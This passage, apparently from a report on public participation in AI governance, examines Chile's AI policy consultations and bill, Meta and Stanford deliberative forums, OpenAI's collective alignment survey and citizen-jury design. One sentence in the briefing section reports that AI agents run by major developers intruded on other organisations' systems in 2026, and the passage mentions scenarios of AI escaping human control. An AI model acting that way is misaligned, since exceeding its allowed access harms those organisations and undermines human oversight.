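Chile went furthest of the three countries in bringing people together to talk. President Sebastián Piñera ordered a national AI policy in August 2019, and officials at first expected experts to lead the work. Mass protests later that year, followed by the pandemic, increased the pressure to involve more people, according to *Building resilient technology policy through public participation* by Guridi, Pertuzé and Cheyre. The science ministry encouraged people to organise their own discussions, arranged others in the regions, and limited the expert committee to an advisory role. When some experts complained about the involvement of lay people, officials argued against dividing participants into experts and non-experts. The OECD describes José Antonio Guridi as the ministerial adviser leading the policy's creation, so this is an insider's account.

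According to the decree approving Chile's national AI policy, published in the Diario Oficial (2021), more than 8,000 people participated. Guridi and his co-authors put the figure at about 10,000. But most of these people attended online seminars. The figures below come from the text of the policy (*Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*), the OECD entry *Chilean Participation Process on AI*, and the science ministry's report on the consultation.

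| Activity, 2020 to early 2021 | People | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 15 online seminars | Over 5,300 | Attended sessions about AI |
| 70 self-organised round tables | About 1,300 | Discussed a ministry outline and sent in their views |
| 69 regional round tables | About 400 | Discussed the policy's themes in ministry workshops |
| Consultation on the draft | 209 | Rated each part and could add comments |

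About 1,700 people, roughly a fifth of the official total, therefore discussed the policy in groups. That is still a large number for an AI policy, especially one prepared during a pandemic.

Academics made up 39% of participants in the regional round tables, and people from industry made up 30%. The self-organised tables attracted a wider mix, with 36% from civil society, 35% from industry and 22% from academia. Letting people organise themselves seems to have helped campaign groups take part. It also allowed a company to fill a table with its own staff, which is harder when participants are chosen by lottery.

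In March 2026 Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for public participation in data and AI, co-hosted an online workshop that featured Chile as one of six "inspiring examples" of participation. Some attendees worried that meetings of "stakeholders" often empower only people with money and expertise. Their concern applies to Chile too, since Hernández and colleagues found no information on whether marginalised groups had taken part.

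The respondents to the draft were even more specialised. Ministerio de Ciencia's *Consulta Pública de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021) reports that 71% were men, 59% had a master's degree or a doctorate, and half lived in the Santiago region. Three regions, including Antofagasta, the centre of Chile's copper mining, had no respondents. *Supporting Participation Processes Using NLP in Constrained Resources Settings* (Guridi, Pertuzé and Zamora, 2024) reports that 6,500 citizens and more than 200 institutions evaluated the draft. The ministry's count of 209 responses, 29 of them from organisations, is more credible because the ministry published the results in detail. The larger figure may include people who attended the seminars.

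### How the ministry used what people said

The ministry had no budget for the process. Two interns sorted the material from the regional tables by hand and senior officials reviewed their work. The analysis took about four months. Guridi and his co-authors later tested whether topic-modelling software could have done this faster. Their comparison also shows that 23 of the draft's 26 objectives had come up at the round tables.

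That overlap is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. The expert committee had already chosen the three main themes, and the ministry had given the self-organised groups an outline to discuss. If officials ask people about training and then write an objective on training, the topics will match regardless of what people said. The software also matched one very broad topic to 11 objectives.

The consultation on the draft provides better evidence because readers can compare two versions of the policy. The draft listed technological infrastructure before talent development, and some respondents feared that Chile would buy equipment before it invested in people. The ministry moved talent to the top, reasoning that skilled people would make Chile a supplier of AI solutions rather than a consumer of technology. It also added an objective on training the existing workforce and made energy efficiency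 a priority in the environment section.

These are real changes with recorded reasons, which is more than Colombia's roadmap offered. But a government can reorder two headings without spending more on training. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation for only 45% of the active AI frameworks they examined in the Global South, so a policy's promises don't reliably show what people will get.

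After the consultation, for example, the ministry added a commitment to update Chile's data protection law and learn from Europe's rules. One organisation that had pressed for this told Hernández and colleagues that the policy still treated the subject superficially. Parliament later passed a new law, but legislation was already pending when the ministry made its commitment, so the consultation probably deserves little credit. The law has not yet taken effect. In October 2026 a Senate committee unanimously backed a bill to postpone it by a year, to December 2027, according to the Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). The delay is meant to give companies and public bodies more time to prepare and the new data protection agency more time to write its rules. A respondent who raised the issue in January 2021 could therefore wait almost seven years for the law to take effect.

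The ministry's figures on public support need similar caution. About 87% of respondents agreed with the policy's general objective of empowering the country to use and develop AI while encouraging debate about its ethics and effects, which few people would oppose. One participant told Hernández and colleagues that the questions were highly suggestive. The ministry's report explains several changes, but Hernández and colleagues found that participants received no reasoned explanation of why the ministry had accepted or rejected their suggestions and could not trace their own comments to the final text.

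### The 2023 round tables and the updated policy

Chile updated its national AI policy after Gabriel Boric became president. According to Ministerio de Ciencia's *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”* (2025), more than 300 people deliberated on the future of AI between June and September 2023, as part of an assessment designed by UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. Another 640 people answered an online consultation on ethics and governance in early 2024.

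Foresight Consulting (2024), which helped the ministry gather the information, describes the 300 as AI experts from civil society, government and academia. It acknowledges that participants in such processes usually select themselves and may not represent society. The official phrase "more than 300 people" is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean a cross-section of the public.

The design of the discussions was more promising. Participants imagined good and bad futures for Chile in 2050, then worked backwards to the actions that would lead to the good ones or prevent the bad ones. The organisers gave each table one of six themes, including work, democracy, the environment, and AI in health, education and security, because they expected a general discussion to produce platitudes. They also held discussions in different regions. People in the north talked more about mining, and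 people in the south talked more about AI's effects on the environment.

Participants worried that a few companies in richer countries controlled the technology. They feared that systems trained on other populations would make biased decisions in Chilean hospitals and schools. They also wanted more investment in local research to reduce dependence on foreign developers.

The updated policy partly reflects these concerns. Its principles include considering the needs and abilities of each part of the country and developing and using AI sustainably, but they are much vaguer than what participants had asked for. For example, the principle on local needs does not specify whether a hospital must test a foreign system on Chilean patients before using it.

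The government did make it easier for citizens to check whether it had carried out promised actions, even if they couldn't find out who had proposed them. Marca Chile's *With more than 100 actions committed to by 2026, Minister of Science* (2024) reports that the update includes 177 actions across 14 ministries, with regular monitoring of progress.

### From the round tables to the AI bill

Boric sent an AI bill to Congress on 7 May 2024. Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024), the message introducing the bill, says that the 2023 round tables had shown the need for regulation. The proposed rules follow the EU AI Act's levels of risk and would ban the uses in the highest one. Public input therefore helped make the case for a law, but there is much less evidence that it helped decide what the law should forbid.

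The people closest to the drafting were also a narrower group. The Senate's working group on AI brought together more than 120 professionals, including philosophers, journalists and engineers. *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), a presentation on the bill, lists three further discussion tables led by the science ministry, for parliamentary advisers, Senate experts and industry, but none for patients, workers or consumers.

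Congress gave little attention to some of the subjects raised in the regions. *Cooling down AI regulation controversies* (Humeres, Cotoras and colleagues, 2025) analysed 51 legislative sessions on AI from 2023 and 2024. It found that legislators tended to put immediate political concerns, such as public safety, ahead of the environment, regional effects and dependence on foreign technology. Speakers often described AI as a neutral tool, which drew attention away from the people who design and deploy it. Industry representatives promoted ethical principles as a substitute for binding rules.

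Humeres and colleagues attribute part of this to the choice of experts. Many of the technical specialists also had ties to companies, and legislators gave less weight to experts from outside computer science. This could happen without anyone suppressing an objection, because a chair can call many witnesses and still hear roughly the same view if most of them share a background.

The 2021 consultation added energy efficiency to the policy, people in the south raised environmental effects again in 2023, and the message accompanying the bill names environmental wellbeing among its principles. But Humeres and colleagues found that legislators sidelined the environment when they discussed regulation, so the documents alone would make the public seem more successful than it was.

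The bill's direction changed after José Antonio Kast replaced Boric. In August 2026 his science minister, Ximena Lincolao, announced plans to replace the entire text. T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reports that she called Boric's version incongruous and objected to its reliance on European rules about risks and prohibitions. She preferred to learn from the United States and Singapore and to encourage investment. *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (Corvalán, 2026) reports that experts warned the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026) reports that the bill has since advanced in the Senate, with the stated aim of matching the rules to each technology's context and actual impact.

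This change complicates Guridi, Pertuzé and Cheyre's argument that broad participation helped Chile's AI policy outlast the government that wrote it. Mexico and Argentina had also published AI strategies in the last year of a government, and the next governments did not continue them. The comparison is reasonable, since Chile published its policy five months before Piñera left office. But a new government can easily keep a policy that places few obligations on companies. The bill has more opponents because it would ban some products and regulate others, and two years after its introduction a new government wanted to rewrite it.

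Kast's ministers could also find some support in the 2023 round tables. Foresight Consulting reports that participants called for industry self-regulation and for sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under official supervision before selling them. Boric's bill included sandboxes too. Either government could cite the discussions in support of its approach, because participants had listed what they wanted and had not been asked to choose between a ban and a lighter rule.

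## Company and international panels on AI

Chile's Congress can forbid some uses of AI, but it can't tell OpenAI or Meta which values to train into a model or when to release the next one. Suppose a patient in Antofagasta asks a clinic's chatbot how many painkillers are safe to take, and the model refuses to answer. A developer's staff in California probably decided which questions the model should refuse. Chile could order the clinic to stop using the chatbot, but that wouldn't get the patient an answer.

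People in importing countries could instead take their complaints to the developer, or to an international body that might influence it. In *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, a report based on workshops in 2024, Davies sees a growing consensus that neither the technology industry nor individual governments can settle such questions alone. His five options for global deliberation range from citizens' reviews of AI summits to an independent global assembly. So far companies have done more than international bodies, probably because a company can hold a panel without anyone else's agreement.

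### Meta's forum on the metaverse

In November 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced community forums, which it called "a new method for making decisions" (*Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums*, 2022). It had already tried the idea on climate misinformation with 257 people in five countries, including Brazil, India and Nigeria. That December, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll for the company on bullying and harassment in the metaverse, shared virtual worlds that people usually enter with a headset.

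More than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part, in 23 languages. A control group of similar size answered the same questionnaires without deliberating. The participants included 786 active social media users in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Presumably few of them owned a headset, so most had to judge virtual worlds from a description.

Ciesla and Siu (2023) explain in *Deliberative Polling in Sub-Saharan Africa* that the groups met by video without human facilitators. Stanford's software managed the speaking queue, encouraged quiet members and intervened when someone was rude. This prevents the kind of influence discussion leaders had in São Tomé, though any slant in the software's prompts would reach every group.

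Participants rated 56 proposals. The figures below, from *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*, cover all 32 countries together and concern members-only virtual spaces.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Give platform owners access to video from these spaces | 59% | 71% |
| Act against creators of spaces with repeated bullying | 57% | 67% |
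| Make those creators take a course in moderation | 67% | 78% |
| Warn users as they enter such a space | 76% | 85% |
| Remove such spaces | 39% | 43% |
| Ban their creators from making more | 38% | 45% |

Participants became more willing to let the company watch private spaces, but most still opposed shutting those spaces down. Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke report that opinions converged regardless of participants' country, and see this as a sign that deliberation can build consensus across borders. That is possible, but the participants had all studied the same briefing, which could also explain the convergence. World Wide Views had the same problem.

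Meta has named one result of the forum. It says the forum "played a direct role" in adding mute assist, which detects speech automatically, to the tools available to creators on Horizon, its virtual reality platform. On the scale of uptake, this counts as a cited influence. Meta does not describe its earlier plans, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have added the tool anyway.

Mute assist also matches what the forum discussed only loosely. Meta says it chose to focus on closed spaces, but the tool works in public worlds. The forum may still have prompted the change, since Stanford asked about public spaces too. Meta has not announced what it did about video from members-only spaces, where participants gave it permission to do something many users would dislike.

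### What Brazilians wanted from chatbots

The next forum, in October 2023, was about which principles should guide generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Participants in each country deliberated separately, including 336 in Brazil.

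The largest effect in Brazil concerned privacy. Support for letting chatbots use a person's past conversations without telling them fell from 42% to 30%. The average rating dropped by 1.06 points out of 10, while the control group's rose by 0.09, so deliberation seems to have lowered the rating by about 1.15 points. Support for using past conversations if people know about it and can delete the conversations rose from 77% to 83%. A developer could turn these two answers into a default setting with little interpretation.

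Most other opinions moved less. In Brazil, the changes on only seven of the 38 proposals differed significantly from the control group's, and chance alone would produce about two such differences.

The answers on romance are much harder to use. After deliberating, 78% of Brazilians thought developers should train chatbots to offer friendly companionship but not romantic relationships. But 64% thought people should be free to interact with chatbots in any way they liked within the law, so at least 42% must have supported both. Only 38% supported letting people do as they liked when another proposal explicitly mentioned romantic relationships and added that users would be informed.

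A company that wanted to sell romantic chatbots could cite the 64%, and campaigners against them could cite the 78%. Participants rated each proposal separately, as in Uganda's district polls, so they did not have to choose between proposals. A citizens' jury asked to write one rule would have had to notice the conflict.

In Brazil, 77% of participants agreed that chatbots should draw perspectives from the country that created them, a higher share than in Germany, Spain or the United States. Taken literally, this means they wanted American perspectives in most of the chatbots that Brazilians use. Yet 62% also wanted chatbots to cite local media and national organisations even where these contradict the maker's values. Some participants may have misread the first proposal, because its phrase "the country in which they were created" left it slightly unclear what "they" meant.

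### How well 336 people represented Brazil

In Brazil, the polling company YouGov interviewed 4,003 people from an opt-in panel. Of these, 1,533 were interested in the event, Stanford invited 1,061, and 336 (8% of those first interviewed) took part and completed the final survey. Chang and colleagues therefore claim too much for Brazil when they call the participants "highly representative" and conclude that the results apply to the general population of each country.

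Weighting corrected the sample for age, gender and education, but the participants still seem to have been unusual. 62% had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Before the event, their average support for the secret use of past conversations was also lower than the control group's, at 5.08 compared with 5.75. This gap of 0.67 points is more than half the size of the effect of deliberation. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may worry more about privacy than people willing only to fill in two surveys.

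The control group still makes it likely that the weekend changed participants' minds, but it cannot show that other Brazilians would have changed theirs the same way. Meta also chose the four countries, all of which have many users of its products. People in a country with few Meta users might care just as much about how chatbots behave, but they would be less likely to be invited.

### AI agents in India, Nigeria and South Africa

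Meta held its 2024 forum mostly in countries that import AI. In October, 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which answer questions and also carry out tasks such as booking a trip. The control group had 1,033 members, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025).

Participants considered 19 proposals. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, published by CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that most participants valued transparency, consent and the security of their data. They were less comfortable with agents completing tasks on their own if users could not see what the agents were doing. They preferred memory to be a setting that people actively choose, rather than one that is on by default or that the agent asks about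 only once.

The groups spoke English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, so someone who speaks only Hausa in Kano, or only Tamil in Chennai, could not have taken part. Such people may have the most to say about an agent that misunderstands instructions and then acts on them.

Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes the results as broad support for "a vision for personalized AI" and links them to the company's plans for "personal superintelligence". It also says that people wanted transparency and control. Stanford's and Meta's summaries are both compatible with the answers, but they suggest different products. Stanford's suggests an agent that forgets unless the user asks it to remember, while Meta's could describe an agent that remembers unless the user turns memory off in a menu.

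More participants had used AI after the forums than before. In Turkey, the share rose from nearly 70% to 84%, and in Brazil in 2023, the share who had tried ChatGPT or a similar tool rose from 62% to 74%. Trying a chatbot is a sensible way to learn about it, but participants in all four countries in 2023 also became more positive about AI, so holding such events poses little commercial risk to a company that sells it.

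Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta for a forum in November 2025. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in India and the United States took part. They favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to those if a person had to approve the final action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing them.

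This forum had better protection against slanted briefings than a company could provide alone. Reviewers of the materials included the American campaign group Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions. Some reviewers also answered participants' questions.

The companies' public reactions give little sign that they changed their plans. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the findings and calls the forum a possible blueprint for further discussion, but does not name any product that changed.

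### Surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI

Global Dialogues, a series run by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, reaches people in many countries more quickly. Participants answer questions online and react to other people's written answers. This is closer to a survey than to deliberation, because participants do not spend a weekend studying and debating the subject.

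One round asked how far people would trust AI agents and which trade-offs they would accept. The Collective Intelligence Project developed these questions with the industry forum, according to its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*. The paper describes trust in AI companies in Asia as high, although the figure is less than a third (31.9%), and trust in governments there as lower, with the opposite pattern in Europe. A regional average is of little use to a government, because people in India and Japan may have quite different reasons for trusting a company.

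OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should respond, including when they should refuse. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Chile, India, Kenya, Mexico and South Africa. Each participant read between five and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

A separate AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched those of participants about 80% of the time, and most disagreements concerned politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, random choices would match half the time, which makes the 80% less impressive. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably affected how the ranking model interpreted the document.

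Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Their reasons included risks that a participant ranking single answers could not have considered, such as political persuasion on a mass scale. Such risks are a fair reason for caution, but also for letting participants discuss them. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposed rules matched what they had meant.

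The exercise was therefore a survey with written explanations. Participants had to read English, which excluded many of the people for whom AI models already work badly. About a third lived in the United States, and the other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each. OpenAI could not learn what Kenyans want from so few people, even if it had chosen them at random.

Still, OpenAI did some things better than Meta. It changed a document that anyone can read, disclosed that it had rejected some proposals, and released the participants' answers so that other researchers could interpret them differently. It also acknowledged limits, including that a largely automated process might not seem legitimate. A later OpenAI page, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, presents this kind of feedback as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of AI, which is an ambitious goal for a survey of 1,000 people.

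### A plan for 10,000 citizens

International organisers have had more trouble holding the meetings they planned. Stanford's lab and Missions Publiques, a French organisation that runs citizen dialogues, launched the Global Coalition for Inclusive AI at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The governments of France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom joined. Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens’ perspectives*, an article by two members of Missions Publiques, describes the coalition's plan for 2025 and 2026, which was to hold local dialogues and a global deliberative poll with 10,000 ordinary citizens from over 100 countries.

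The École normale supérieure and Yale University organised the first event, a much smaller student assembly of nearly 70 people in Paris during the summit. It produced proposals at local and global levels, but students at a summit do not represent the world's population well.

According to *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026), the coalition was still planning the global poll in late May 2026, 17 months into the two-year period. The launch is therefore evidence of support from governments and campaign groups, but not of what citizens in 100 countries think.

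The plan was ambitious but plausible, since an earlier Missions Publiques project, We, the Internet, involved more than 5,500 people in 77 countries. Even if the coalition reaches its target of 10,000 people in 100 countries, it would have only about 100 people per country, so each national result would have a margin of error of around 10 percentage points. That would be enough to find large differences between regions, but not to settle a close question in a single country such as Peru.

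### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

The Citizens' Track is a campaign to give public deliberation a regular place in international meetings on AI. Its website, Citizens' Track on AI, names Connected by Data as the interim secretariat and lists the Global Coalition among the supporters. The campaign's main target is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum where governments, companies and other organisations discuss AI.

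In its written submission to the first Dialogue, the campaign proposed several measures that would each have cost less than flying in a global assembly. It asked the UN to pick questions that needed wider debate and to invite citizens' assemblies around the world to report back in 2027. It also suggested video links so that members of the public could question experts at the meeting, and a system for tracking how public input affected the discussions.

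Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier (2026) report in *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* that the Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 with more than 2,000 participants from different regions and sectors. The campaign published its white paper alongside the meeting, on 7 July according to MLex (2026). According to Davies's summary in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the white paper recommends that officials create "docking points", set places in their procedures where they hear and consider citizens' conclusions. The paper also recommends that funders pay for local assemblies and for the organisations that connect them to global meetings.

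The paper also claims that participation "cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock" and makes decisions harder to capture. Earlier cases give only weak support for this. A jury in Mali probably delayed a law by some months, and Mongolia's parliament interpreted a vague answer as support for more seats. Neither case suggests that citizens' recommendations would overcome a disagreement between the United States and China.

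The campaign's better example is a 2025 consultation for Britain's education ministry. Teachers used a toolkit to run classroom discussions about AI, and more than 1,000 pupils gave their views over six weeks. Davies reports that the consultation changed the government's standards for AI in schools. He works for the organisation behind the project, but the claim is plausible because the ministry had asked for the views and controlled the standards. The UN Dialogue, by contrast, has no control over chatbots or when they are released.

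The Dialogue's co-chairs spoke with civil society groups in Geneva at a session of a larger event coordinated with the campaign, according to the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups and others. The session gave the organisers access to the people running the Dialogue but not a docking point, and on 31 July the campaign published recommendations for how the next Dialogue could support one.

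The next Dialogue is due in New York in 2027, and a separate AI summit will take place in Geneva that year. The organisers hope that hundreds of community assemblies will contribute to the Dialogue. In its July notes, Connected by Data (2026) acknowledged that the next steps had no dedicated budget. The campaign scheduled workshops for September to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies. Until those assemblies meet, the Citizens' Track mainly represents the organisations that support it and is not yet a form of public input.

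### Inclusion, fairness and consequences

None of these efforts passes all three tests of legitimacy, though they fail for different reasons.

| Process | Who was included? | Was the process fair? | Did it have consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Stanford forums | Samples from countries that were mostly large Meta markets or regions of interest | Expert panels and vetted briefings, on subjects the companies chose | One product feature that Meta credits to a forum |
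| Global Dialogues | People online in many countries | Little study or debate; questions written with industry partners | No product change that the project reports for the agents round |
| OpenAI's public input | About 1,000 readers of English | No discussion; OpenAI chose the prompts | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Global Coalition | Nearly 70 students, against a target of 10,000 people | A plan for balanced deliberation, not yet tested at scale | Proposals from students |
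| Citizens' Track | Mostly organisations so far | An open campaign with its own goals | Contact with the UN co-chairs |

The companies choose what the panels discuss, which is a bigger weakness than how they sample participants. Meta asked how chatbots should behave toward users, not whether it should release a particular chatbot. Its published criteria require a forum topic to affect a whole category of decisions and "not just a single product". A proposal to delay a model's release in Nigeria until it works well in Hausa would probably fail that requirement, even though national law cannot govern that kind of decision.

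In November 2025, Meta held a separate forum on wearable devices with 550 people in India and the United States. This forum came closer to addressing power, since one of its guiding questions was who should decide the rules for the technology. If participants answered that governments should, Meta could pass the answer on, but acting on it would mean giving up some control.

### Credit without power

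Critics can point out that a company gains a good deal from holding a panel, whatever it does afterwards. At the end of the metaverse forum, 79% of participants were confident that Meta would take the results seriously. Meta earned this goodwill before doing anything with the answers. It could also cite the representative samples and Stanford's involvement when politicians asked how it made decisions.

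Meta chooses the subject, countries and date of each forum, and participants cannot appeal if it ignores the outcome. Its description of the forums has also become more modest. In 2022 it called them a "new method for making decisions", but by 2026 it described them as a source of insights that "inform the development of our products and policies". The later wording is more accurate, but participants in the first forum had reason to expect more influence.

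The argument for company panels is that developers make the decisions that people abroad want to influence, and can act on public input at once. Chile's AI bill has been in Congress for more than two years. A developer can change a chatbot's instructions overnight, and the change applies in Chile and Kenya without a vote in either country. OpenAI changed its Model Spec through an internal review. Even an assembly with a perfectly representative sample and a UN invitation would have to persuade the company, or a government with power over it, to act.

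Developers can also build public input into the model itself. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers gathered Americans' preferences on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. They turned the results into a written set of principles and trained a language model to follow them. Nothing in the method prevents a developer from doing the same with Brazilians or Kenyans, so technical difficulty is a weak excuse for ignoring the public.

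This defence is a good argument for addressing recommendations to developers, but a much weaker one for letting them run the panels. A developer could act just as quickly on the conclusions of a panel organised by someone else. It could also promise to answer each recommendation by a fixed date, as some public authorities have done, without giving up the final decision.

The best test of whether public panels influence a company or a government is how it responds to a result it dislikes. In Meta's forums, Brazilians turned against the use of past conversations without the user's knowledge, a result Meta had reason to dislike because such data helps a company personalise its products. Meta promises on its website to publish updates on how the forums affect its decisions. An update that compared its chatbots' default settings with the Brazilian results, and explained any difference, would answer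 much of the criticism. Another feature like mute assist would not, because nobody at the company had an obvious reason to oppose mute assist.

Even a developer willing to follow a panel's advice doesn't control every decision that matters to people abroad. When the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic disagreed but complied. A panel of South Africans could have advised the company on which questions the model should refuse, but it could not have kept the model available in South Africa.

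## How to collect public input on AI values and risk

To get useful answers about AI, organisers need to ask questions that ordinary people can answer. Some are about what matters to people, such as whether patients mind describing their symptoms to a machine. Others are about which risks people will accept and for what benefit. How likely a harm is, however, is a factual question, so citizens need to see the evidence and be told where experts disagree.

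### Separating values, acceptable risk and likelihood

A single decision can mix all of these questions. In the earlier triage example, for every 1,000 patients, the cautious setting caught three more emergencies than the looser one but sent 140 more people to hospital unnecessarily, or about 47 unnecessary trips for each extra emergency caught. That ratio is an estimate of fact, so a jury can't change it by voting. Whether catching one more emergency is worth 47 unnecessary trips is a question about acceptable risk, and the people who would pay for the trips can answer it as well as any doctor.

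It helps if the jury sets a limit instead of choosing a setting. Suppose it accepts up to 60 wasted trips per emergency. If a trial later shows that the true figure is 80, the ministry can switch to the looser setting without asking the jury again, because its limit did not depend on the doctors' first estimate.

Citizens have less authority to accept a risk for others than for themselves. Forty-five jurors who live near a hospital might approve a setting that endangers the five who live a day's walk away. The ministry should therefore report how the people most exposed to a risk answered, as well as the overall result.

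Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AI rests on dilemmas about values, though people often treat it as a highly technical issue. That is a good reason to involve citizens, but not to let them vote on whether a safety test was adequate. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, suggests a sensible division of work. Citizens would set out values and limits on what officials may do in an emergency before one occurs. Officials and specialists would handle the emergency, and citizens would later review whether officials had kept to those values and limits.

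### A fair briefing on slowing AI down

Experts disagree widely about severe risks from the most advanced AI. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called for slower development. President Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. Chile's foreign ministry can't set the pace of AI development, but it could ask a citizens' jury whether Chile should support an international slowdown at the United Nations.

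The jury's briefing could begin with what both sides accept, including that the intrusions happened. It should then separate two disputes that are easy to confuse: how likely more capable systems are to escape human control and cause a catastrophe, and whether a slowdown would give China the lead. Someone can think a catastrophe quite likely and still oppose a slowdown because they expect China to ignore it. A film that only contrasted worried experts with unworried ones would omit this view.

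The briefing should give each expert's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, with their reasons. If half the experts say 1% and half say 20%, the average is 10.5%, which none of them believes. Jurors also need to know roughly how many experts hold each view, since calling one witness per side can make it look as if half the field holds a fringe position.

Vivid forecasts need particular care because each added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as told but can make it more convincing. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes one of the best known, *AI 2027*, as a month-by-month account of a race to superintelligence that might end in humans losing control. A fair briefing could pair such a scenario with an equally detailed one in which safeguards work, or leave both out.

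The briefing should also state what each side stands to gain. A slowdown might benefit a company that is already among the leaders, and Trump says he wants to preserve an American lead. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have also asked the US government to back an international slowdown. Their commercial motive is less obvious, but they may not be typical of their colleagues because they chose to sign.

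Jurors could then say whether they would accept new medicines arriving two years later to halve the risk of a catastrophe if that risk were 20%, 1% or 0.1%. If most would accept the delay even at 1%, the ministry doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 1% or 20%. If most would accept it only at 20%, the experts' disagreement matters a great deal, and the ministry should tell the public so.

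### A process for the triage chatbot

A health ministry that wants advice on a triage chatbot could convene 50 people before it invites bids. It might ask them, "Under what conditions, if any, should public clinics use a chatbot to advise patients where to seek care?" The options should include spending the money on nurses instead. Each choice in the table is meant to prevent a failure that has already happened elsewhere or could easily happen here.

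| Choice | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Meet before the ministry invites bids | Advice that comes too late, as with GM soybeans in Argentina |
| Have the health minister commission the process | A verdict addressed to a body without the power to act, as in Sikasso |
| Recruit at people's homes, by lottery | Leaving out patients who are offline |
| Have supporters and opponents of the chatbot approve the briefing | A script by one side, as at Prajateerpu |
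| Assign facilitators to groups at random, with separate note-takers | A leader steering a group or misreporting it, as may have happened in São Tomé |
| Collect final answers privately | Members agreeing in public with a view they don't hold |
| Publish a reasoned reply within 60 days | Recommendations disappearing without explanation, as in Colombia |

The organisers could fill 45 seats by lottery and reserve the other five for people with disabilities or long-term illnesses, who might use the chatbot most. This departs from a pure lottery, so they should announce it in advance.

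Approving the briefing could take weeks if either side can block it. A better rule would let the vendor, the nurses' union and independent doctors challenge any sentence. If they can't agree on a correction, the briefing would include both versions. A boycott weakened the hearings in Mali. The ministry can guard against one because, as the customer, it can refuse bids from any company that won't answer the members' questions.

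The members should also decide how many missed emergencies would require clinics to stop using the chatbot. Suppose the trial covers 10,000 patients, of whom 200 have an emergency. At the cautious setting, the chatbot should miss about ten. If the members set the limit at 20, a chatbot that works as promised would reach it by bad luck less than 1% of the time. A lower limit would protect patients sooner but make it more likely that clinics stop using a chatbot that works as promised. Statisticians can calculate that trade-off for the members, who can then choose the limit. The clinics would need to follow up the patients whom the chatbot sent home to find out which emergencies it had missed.

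An assembly in Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, gives some idea of the time involved. Over three weekends, 40 randomly selected residents considered how their local government should use AI, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. They spent more than 1,000 hours in total, about 25 each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. With 35 recommendations, officials can carry out the easy ones and claim success, so the health ministry should ask its assembly members to name the five that matter most.

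A Brazilian case is closer to the health ministry's problem. In December 2025, 226 people took part in an online deliberation on how public legal aid services should govern and buy AI. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) list the event in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, but they found no published report on it. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the legal aid services learned anything from the discussion. The reply deadline in the table would at least require the health ministry to show whether it had learned anything.

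### Testing whether the briefing decided the answer

Even a briefing that both sides approve can favour one answer. Hendrix compares five American polls from 2026, each with different question wording, in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Timing and sampling may explain part of the difference, but a politician could still cite whichever figure supported her position.

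An organiser can measure this effect by writing two fair briefings with the same facts and giving each to a random half of the participants. One might open with the emergencies the chatbot would catch, and the other with the unnecessary trips it would cause. If the halves reach different conclusions, the order or emphasis probably caused the difference.

The test needs a lot of people. The usual formula for the number who must receive each version is

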